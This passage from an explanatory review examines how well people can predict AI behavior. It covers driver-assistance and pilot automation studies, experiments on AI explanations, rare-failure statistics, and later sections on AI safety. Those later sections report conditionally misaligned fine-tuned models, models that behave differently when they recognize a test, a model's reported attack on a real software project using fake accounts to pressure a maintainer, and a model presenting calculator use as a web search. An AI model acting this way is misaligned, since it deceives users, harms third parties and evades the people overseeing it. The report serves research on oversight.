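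A Tesla owner could discover this mistake in seconds by moving the wheel. But only 13% of Tesla owners said they preferred to be involved in the steering, and only 11% said they would steer to one side of the lane on an empty road while the system was on. People who leave the steering to the car have little chance to see how it responds when they steer.

Even drivers who do steer may not notice when lane centering becomes inactive. In a second 2019 study, the IIHS showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes. Most of those without training struggled to tell from the dashboard when lane centering was inactive.

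Owners were also confused about when they could take their hands off the wheel, with some trusting the car too much and others too little. Tesla's and Nissan's systems required hands on the wheel, yet 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. General Motors' and Ford's systems allowed hands-free driving on certain roads, but 59% of General Motors owners and 46% of Ford owners thought the systems weren't designed for extended hands-free use.

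Drivers may have learned something from their cars that they can't put into words. Mueller and colleagues also showed them a video in which their car came up behind a swerving pickup truck towing a trailer. While passing it, 3% of Nissan owners and 7% of Ford owners said they would have no hands on the wheel, compared with 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of General Motors owners. The researchers suggest that a system that stays on when the driver steers makes people more willing to take part in the driving, whether or not they know it works this way. But people who choose different cars may also have already had different habits.

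Crash investigations provide a different kind of evidence. In March 2019, a Tesla drove under the side of a tractor-trailer in Florida, killing its driver. According to the IIHS, a preliminary investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The same was true of fatal Tesla crashes in 2016 and 2018. The drivers may have misunderstood the system, but these findings don't establish that, because a driver who knows the rules can also ignore them.

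### Airline pilots and the flight computer

Unlike car owners, who can start using partial automation without any instruction, airline pilots take a course on their aircraft's automation and must pass a four-hour simulator test, yet the automation still surprises them. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300 and its flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route. The system has many modes, including one that holds a compass heading the pilot has selected and one that follows a planned descent. It can change modes by itself, such as when the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

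The researchers first sent a survey to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. The pilots who replied had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be lower among all pilots.

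The pilots also described what had surprised or confused them. Most of the trouble came from functions they knew, in less familiar circumstances. Thirty-eight reports were about how the computer calculated and flew a descent, and 28 were about modes that changed by themselves. Only 14 were about modes and features that the pilots rarely used, and pilots said they didn't consider these very important.

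Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected. The airline's aircraft ran three slightly different software versions, so a format that worked in one cockpit could fail in another. This is a real-life example of the problem that Bansal and colleagues studied with software updates, in which what a user correctly learned about one version is wrong for another.

In one reported incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but didn't change the cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent, the aircraft dropped at 6,000 feet per minute as the computer tried to get it back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.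 The pilots knew how to use the descent function but had not foreseen how it would behave after an ordinary change of plan.

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They built problems into the flight and, during quiet periods, asked the pilots what the system would do next.

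Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, but most failed at other tasks.

| Task or question | Pilots who gave an incomplete or wrong answer (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 15 |
| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 15 |
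| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode once it is following the runway's guidance signals | 17 |

The first of these could be dangerous. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the automatic throttle keeps moving the levers toward takeoff power. Pilots who pull the levers back must also disconnect it, or the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left this step out, though three of them realized their mistake when the researchers asked about it directly. One of the four who included the step thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

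Experience helped with some tasks. The next table counts the pilots in each group who had a particular difficulty.

| Difficulty | Pilots finishing training (of 6) | Experienced pilots (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not program a temporary descent to avoid other traffic | 5 | 0 |
| Could not say what the system does if the aircraft climbs too steeply | 6 | 5 |
| Forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering new targets | 5 | 2 |
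| Switched on the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude | 3 | 5 |

Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the groups on most other tasks, including the aborted takeoff. This is consistent with pilots learning what they practice, because they often have to change altitude for traffic but rarely abort a takeoff. However, a group of six is too small to rule out moderate differences.

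Pilots did not always know what they didn't understand about the automation. In the survey, 67% of pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand, compared with 28% of less experienced pilots. But many experienced pilots in the simulator study had gaps in their knowledge, and one participant said afterward, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods took this as a sign of overconfidence. The comparison is loose because different pilots took part in the two studies. The more experienced pilots may well have understood the system better than the less experienced ones without understanding all of it.

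Pilots can also make mistakes when they remember how the automation works. Three pilots knew how the automatic throttle behaves during takeoff but didn't use this knowledge when they described how to abort one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. A person can recite it but doesn't think of it when it is needed, so a written test of how the throttle works would not have revealed the problem.

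### When does long use teach the limits?

These studies suggest why people can use a system for years and still misjudge it. When unusual conditions are rare, users have many uneventful trips that confirm the system's usual behavior and give them no reason to recall what else it might do. People also settle into methods that work for them. Sarter and Woods found that pilots relied on a small set of familiar modes, which kept them away from the parts of the system they didn't understand. Similarly, Tesla owners who never steer don't find out what happens when they do.

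If this explanation is right, how long people use a system should matter less than whether they encounter its limits. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models of ADAS Technology*, a six-month study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, provides some support. The groups of drivers with low knowledge of their driver assistance systems did not improve, and some understood less at the end than at the beginning. Drivers' scores also didn't predict how well they handled unusual situations in a simulator, but the COVID-19 pandemic had left the study with too few participants to conclude much from this.

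Other studies found that people's mental models became more accurate with use. Mueller and colleagues cite several, although their own survey found no sign that experience helped owners recognize how their systems respond to steering. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues exposed 26 people, some of whom already used ACC, to a situation the system could not handle. They report that drivers' mental models became more accurate after experience, and that these models, but not trust in the system, influenced how drivers reacted to the failure.

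These results are compatible with the explanation because the drivers in the 2015 experiment had experienced a failure. In Beggiato's simulator, too, drivers who had read nothing about the system's problems became watchful after experiencing just one. A single obvious failure can evidently teach people about a limit they wouldn't discover in months of trouble-free driving. But it may not always do so, since some of the owners who had once had to take over suddenly still felt comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

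Learning this way is also risky, because the first failure, harmless in the simulator, could cause a crash on a real road. Drivers who were surprised by the problems also trusted the system less after each drive, while drivers who knew about them in advance trusted it more. Beggiato therefore recommends telling drivers about all of a system's limits at the start and reminding them from time to time of any they haven't encountered, for example with messages on the dashboard.

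## Do explanations and training make an AI easier to predict?

Developers can warn users about a system's limits, as Beggiato recommends. They can also train users on chosen examples or have the system explain its outputs. Explanations have made some systems easier to predict but not others, and they often raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In one experiment, simple feedback on what the AI had done helped people predict its behavior, but explanations did not.

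### How researchers test an explanation

In the usual experiment, people predict an AI's outputs, study explanations, and then predict again. The rise in accuracy measures how useful the explanations were. Researchers now use the same design for language models, for example in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

The explanation must not give away the output people are asked to predict. Suppose a program labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its explanation of one label is that the word "dreadful" counted heavily toward "negative". Readers can name that label without learning how the program treats other reviews. An explanation that only stated the output would get a perfect score. Researchers avoid giving away the answer by explaining some inputs and testing people on others, or by explaining one input and testing people on an altered version of it.

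Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both methods. They tested 29 students, ten of them twice, on two programs. One labeled film reviews, and the other used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The programs got half the test items wrong, so a student who always gave the true answer would score 50%. Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 63% of the film labels and 71% of the income labels.

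The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. The best known, LIME, estimates how strongly each word or fact pushed the program toward its output. It raised accuracy on the income program by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. On film reviews it added only one point, and none of the other four methods had a clear effect on either program. One of them, which showed a similar case from the program's training data, raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points when the researchers combined the results for both programs. But they made 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance even if the explanations had no effect.

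One example shows how an explanation could fail to help students predict the label of an edited review. The program rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method explained this by the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the label after several words had changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no information about reviews without that word.

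Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that students in such a test see the same items twice, always without explanations the first time, so some of the gain may come from practice. Practice probably doesn't account for all of LIME's 11-point gain, since students who saw other explanations of the income program had the same practice and gained five points or less.

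### Feedback compared with explanations

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested explanations and feedback in the same experiment. Their AI, Vicki, answered questions about images. Each of 280 online workers got one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", for 100 images. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 images, some workers learned after each prediction what Vicki had done. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

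| What workers predicted | Without earlier feedback | With earlier feedback | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Vicki would be right | 63% | 76% | 58% (always "right") |
| Vicki's exact answer | 21% | 51% | 31% (its commonest answer to that question) |

Feedback raised the first score from about 0.10 to 0.42, after correction for the baseline. Workers without feedback did worse than the baseline at predicting exact answers because they didn't know which answers Vicki tended to give. Workers with feedback learned that Vicki usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time.

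Some workers also saw explanations, either a chart of how confident Vicki was in its top five answers (without the answers themselves) or heatmaps of the parts of the image that had influenced its answer. Neither made a significant difference, whether or not workers also got feedback. The researchers tried the task themselves and found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

The confidence chart may have contained little information that could help people predict Vicki's failures. When the researchers trained a neural network to predict these failures from Vicki's five highest confidence values, it was right only 61% of the time. A network given the values for all 1,000 possible answers was right 81% of the time, so the full set of values contained useful signs of failure, most of which the chart left out.

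Vicki was easier to learn than the baseball classifier in Glasgow's experiment, where 60 rounds of feedback taught people little. Each worker in the Vicki experiment saw only one question, and many of Vicki's errors followed a simple habit. The Vicki experiment can't show whether someone who has learned how Vicki answers a question about rain can predict its answers to questions about umbrellas.

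### When a heatmap helps

Colin and colleagues found that the value of heatmaps depends on the task. They recruited 1,150 people for three experiments. In each, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new ones. They did this three times, with different images each time. Some saw heatmaps while they studied, but nobody saw them during the tests. Each person was in only one condition, which avoids the practice problem in Hase and Bansal's design. The table shows accuracy in the last test for the control groups and for two of the six heatmap methods.

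| What participants studied | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels only | 63% | 79% | 59% |
| Also a heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 61% | 80% | 49% |
| Also a Grad-CAM heatmap | 84% | 82% | 54% |
| Also a SmoothGrad heatmap | 78% | 86% | 61% |

The husky and wolf classifier had learned to judge the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A heatmap that highlights the snow reveals this mistake almost immediately. For the foxes, where the classifier misclassified half of the images shown, none of the six methods helped.

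The researchers suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not which feature matters there. If the classifier relies on a fox's ears, the heatmap highlights the ears in both species, and the viewer still has to work out whether their shape, width or color matters. The finding that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two categories supports this. Three tasks are too few to settle the question, but the fox task is the closest of the three to what an overseer needs, because people have to understand the failures of a generally capable classifier.

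### A simple model whose mistakes people still miss

A developer can build a system simple enough for users to work out its predictions themselves, instead of explaining a complicated one. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting amount. Every version gave the same price for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

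People who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's price best, while those who saw the eight-fact formula did worse than people who saw no formula. A visible formula evidently helps only if people can keep track of it.

Being able to predict the model did not help people notice when it was wrong. The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

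This may have happened partly because participants had to predict the model's price before giving their own. Those who knew the formula correctly predicted a very high price, which may have raised their own estimates. Those who didn't know it wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they predicted a lower price and then gave more sensible estimates of their own.

But the same thing happened in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to predict the model's price first. The researchers think that people who were busy with the formula overlooked the strange layout. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, people with and without the formula corrected the price about equally. The formula also did no harm in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model. The formula helped people predict the model's price but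 distracted them from noticing that the case was unusual, and they needed to do both to catch the mistake.

### When language models explain themselves

A chatbot's plain-language explanations are easier to follow than heatmaps or formulas, but they can make sense and still be a poor guide to what the chatbot will say next. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

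Chen and colleagues had people read GPT-4's explanations of its answers to yes-or-no questions and judge what answers the explanations implied for related questions. GPT-4's answers matched these judgments 81% to 84% of the time, excluding questions where people thought the explanation implied no answer. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped. Explanations that people rated as more convincing were no better for predicting GPT-4's answers (the correlation was about 0.02). Training a chatbot to write explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

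In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

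The gain was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may well be due to chance. Confidence rose much more, although part of that increase may come from seeing each question a second time. Explanations worked best when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. They helped little when the new question changed a premise, for example by replacing the king of France with a president. Accuracy on such questions was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, worse than tossing a coin. Some explanations misled people whose first prediction had been right. One, about mail carriers, compared their work to more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

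### Can an AI stand in for the human predictor?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models make the predictions instead. These studies often find larger benefits from explanations. When Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors, explanations raised the stronger one's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 30, compared with two points for people. The models could apparently decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the AI and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that the explanations of every model it evaluated helped another AI predict that model's answers.

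Poché and colleagues found in September 2026 that AI predictors can largely bypass the explanations, apparently by classifying each text themselves. In a task about the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation correctly linked dentists to words such as "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor". The predictors' average score was 71% with either explanation. Explanations made more difference on tasks that were hard to solve directly, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance.

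Researchers can try to prevent this shortcut by replacing category names with labels such as "Class_1", but an explanation can still reveal what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that named the category behind each label. It contained no information about how the classifier behaves, yet it scored higher than every real explanation of its type. They recommend including a fake like this in future tests, so that researchers don't take a high score as proof of a good explanation. They also recommend using more items that the classifier gets wrong.

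Explanations do not help in every automated test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behavior from language models and tested which changes to the prompt would stop it. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Other AI systems then had to predict the effects of such edits. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve these predictions, although all three had helped uncover planted behavior in earlier research. Their descriptions usually included both the edited detail and the behavior, but hardly ever the causal link between them. The experiment did not test people, who might use the tools differently but would also have to work out that link themselves.

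### Teaching people where an AI fails

Kulesza's listeners were taught how their music recommender worked, but training can also show people where an AI fails. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) taught people when to rely on an AI by having them work through selected cases. They assumed that people judge a new case by the most similar one they remember, so their method selects a small set of examples, each representing a group of similar cases where the AI is reliable or unreliable, and helps people see how widely each lesson applies.

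The researchers tried this with online workers who used an AI's help to answer questions that required combining facts from several passages. Performance improved among workers who drew the right lessons from the examples. Those workers may also have been more careful or better at the task, so this is weaker evidence than an improvement among everyone who received the training. In addition, the study measured how well people worked with the AI, not how accurately they predicted it.

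The feedback in the experiment with Vicki was also a form of training, and it did improve people's predictions. The benefit carried over to new images and persisted after the feedback stopped. But the test followed within minutes and used the same question and the same AI. Neither experiment shows whether people would remember what they had learned a month later, or whether it would help them with another system. The benefit may well fade for failures that seldom occur, since Beggiato's drivers forgot limits they had read about but never encountered.

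### Feeling that one understands

Explanations more reliably improve people's sense of understanding than their actual understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations made people feel they understood a system better but had mixed effects on measured understanding. Hase and Bansal's students were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of four methods that did not clearly improve their predictions, and the researchers found no sign that students predicted better after explanations they had rated highly.

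People believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, none of them technical experts. Participants studied explanations of how much each factor contributed to individual predictions, and had to infer from them how the system behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. Answering a few test questions may therefore make users more realistic about what they know, even if they learn nothing about the AI from the questions.

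In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then reworded the explanations to sound less certain when the model's internal confidence was low. With these explanations, people's estimates were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

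An explanation can do more than reassure people if it contains an argument they can check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding its explanation barely changed accuracy (49%) but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

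The result differed for written logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got four of the ten questions wrong, and each group had 20 people.

| | AI's answer only | Answer and AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the correct answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how well they predicted its behavior. People failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers, even though they had the explanation in front of them and could compare each step with the question to look for the faulty one.

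## Can ordinary use reveal behavior that is rare or depends on context?

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI failed often enough for every participant to see it happen. In everyday use, a particular failure may occur only once in thousands of uses, or only on certain topics, so a person can use the AI for months without seeing it. Someone can therefore predict an AI's usual behavior almost perfectly and still not know that it sometimes does something harmful.

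### What 50 clean interactions rule out

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 interactions. A user who always expects a harmless answer is right 99.9% of the time but foresees none of the failures. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 50 interactions is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

The table shows how this chance depends on the failure rate and the amount of use.

| Failure rate | 50 interactions | 1,000 interactions | 10,000 interactions |
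|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A clean record does limit how high the failure rate can be, but not by much. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a user would have only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For 50 interactions,

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 5.8%

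After n interactions without a failure, the highest failure rate a user can't rule out is about 3/n. For 50 interactions, that is 6%, or about one failure in 17 uses. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 interactions without a failure, or ten a day for ten months.

This also assumes the user recognizes every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate is 58% after 50 interactions with no noticed failures.

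Companies can examine far more interactions, but they can still miss rare behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI looked for new kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT after it released GPT-5.4. An automated audit of about 700,000 sampled replies found none, but the researchers could rule out only behaviors more common than about one in 35,000. The 3/n rule would give a limit almost seven times lower. Theirs was higher because they assumed that the audit might miss any behavior that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehavior.

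### When past use is a poor sample

These calculations assume that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely and that past interactions are like future ones. Both assumptions are often false in real use.

If the chatbot gave harmful answers to 10% of questions about combining medicines and to no others, and these made up 1% of all questions, its overall failure rate would be one in 1,000. A nurse who asked only about combining medicines would have a better than 99% chance of getting a harmful answer within 50 questions, while a programmer who asked only about code would never get one. If the programmer asked about combining medicines after 3,000 harmless answers about code, the chance would still be 10%.

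Fifty similar requests may reveal little more than a few would. In Beggiato's study, drivers took the same route ten times and forgot limits of the system that they had read about but not experienced. A record without problems also becomes somewhat less informative whenever the developer updates the AI.

### A million interactions, and perhaps no report

Many users together see far more failures than any one of them does. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate to get the expected number of failures. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 interactions, a million interactions would produce about ten. But if users notice one in ten of these failures and report one in 100 of those they notice, the expected number of reports is

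10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.01

The chance of one or more reports is then at most 1%, and 100 million interactions would produce one report on average. This average holds even if failures are not independent, although they may occur in clusters.

The rates of noticing and reporting are invented, and the expected number of reports depends heavily on them. If users noticed half of the failures and reported half of those, the developer could expect two or three reports per million interactions. Even so, the ten failures might happen to ten people who don't know each other, and each might dismiss it as a one-time glitch.

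### Behavior that depends on context

Conditional behavior depends on a system's situation, including the topic, the apparent user, the length of the task, and whether the system seems to be in a test. Such behavior can be common in one situation and absent from all others.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) created language models like this in *Conditional misalignment* to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. In the original 2025 experiments, models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

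In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty percent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked the model general questions and versions of the same questions about fish or the sea. The general questions never produced a misaligned answer. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. At that rate, someone who asked ten such questions would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer. Users who didn't ask such questions might never see one.

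Formatting instructions can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answers as Python code, a condition few users would think to test.

The experiments show that a model can pass a standard test and still misbehave in a context that the test leaves out. The researchers describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, and they knew which cues to try because they had chosen the training data, so the experiments don't show how common such behavior is in commercial chatbots. A low overall rate of misalignment can also hide large changes in individual behaviors, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

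Long tasks are riskier even if a system behaves the same way throughout. An agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing at each step has a 1% chance of failing at least once in ten steps, but a 39% chance in 500. Long tasks also expose the agent to situations that short ones rarely produce. Williams and colleagues note that agents can use tools hundreds of times in a task, for example to search files or run programs, and that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior. Someone who tries an agent on a few short tasks will probably see neither problem.

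### Systems that can recognize a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. For every type of test, it classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers examined the internal activity of six models and could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts better than chance.

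Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

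Another model did behave differently when told about a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, tested two Anthropic models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

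A model can also mistake real life for a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded in its reasoning, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Asking a model what an action would do is therefore not a reliable way to predict whether it will take that action.

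Ordinary users may see behavior that a formal test would miss, because their conversations rarely look like tests. They partly lose this advantage over professional testers when they deliberately try to find a chatbot's limits. Williams and colleagues observed that many of the real conversations GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were informally testing what the model could do or wanted help with school assignments.

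### Do specialists see it coming?

Specialists know far more than ordinary users about how developers train these systems, but emergent misalignment surprised them too. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the researchers who discovered it surveyed experts before publishing, and the responses showed that the result was highly unexpected. Technical knowledge was therefore not enough to foresee an important failure. This one finding can't show how often experts are wrong about AI behavior in general, partly because researchers may be more likely to run such a survey when they expect a surprise.

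AI systems also find such failures hard to predict. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave AI forecasters a description of a model, a sample of its fine-tuning data, and a type of misbehavior, such as deception or flattery. The forecasters estimated the chance that the fine-tuning would make this misbehavior meaningfully more common.

The increase occurred in only about 22% of the test cases, so the researchers also scored forecasts on a balanced set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% on this set and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

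The best method scored 69.7%, or 0.39 when corrected for the baseline. An AI read the data and rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehavior. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how often that type of misbehavior had emerged in other models and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning. Users of a commercial chatbot have almost none of this information. The researchers measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it does in open conversation.

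### Forecasting rare outputs from a small sample

Testers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how likely each query is to cause a failure. A model's replies vary, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each query, either by asking it many times or by using the probabilities the model gives to possible words.

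They then look at the most dangerous queries. In a larger sample, the worst query will usually be more dangerous, and the researchers found that its danger grows in a fairly regular way:

−log(pₙ) = C × n^(−k)

Here pₙ is the probability that the worst of n queries produces the behavior. The researchers estimate C and k from the ten most dangerous queries in their sample.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. The probability has risen from 10^−4 to 10^−3, so the exponent has moved a quarter of the way to zero. If it moves a quarter of the remaining way with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be −2.25 for 10,000 queries and about −1.69 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 2%, or one harmful answer in 50 attempts, which is about 20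 times the highest rate among the 1,000 queries sampled.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The forecasts are useful but imprecise, since a forecast of 2% would count as a success if the true figure were anywhere from 0.2% to 20%.

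The method also assumes that the sample and real use contain the same mix of queries. If a model misbehaves only when people mention fish, a sample with no mention of fish would not reveal the problem. Testers must also know which behavior they are looking for.

Williams and colleagues avoid part of this problem by starting from real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to measure how often 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred. They used these rates as forecasts and compared them with the new model's behavior after release. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, while tests based on deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts of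 exact rates were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same.

Their largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The prediction was too low mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real ChatGPT environment closely enough. At the actual rate, a user who received 50 replies would have had less than a 2% chance of encountering the behavior, and might not have noticed it because the answer could still be correct.

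## How far can users and deployers serve as informal overseers?

A single user often can't predict an AI's common failures and may never see its rare ones. But overseeing an AI involves more than prediction, and many people can share the work. An informal overseer is expected to notice an AI's misbehavior and report or stop it, despite not being a trained evaluator. Both users and deployers can play this role. Deployers are organizations that use an AI system someone else built, such as a bank that buys a program to score loan applicants.

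### Which steps need prediction?

Successful oversight takes five steps. The table applies them to the programmer whose coding agent might open a file of passwords.

| Step | Example | Does it need prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Expect normal behavior | The programmer knows which files the agent usually opens | Yes |
| Notice a departure | The programmer sees in the agent's log that it opened the password file | Only if the behavior doesn't look wrong by itself |
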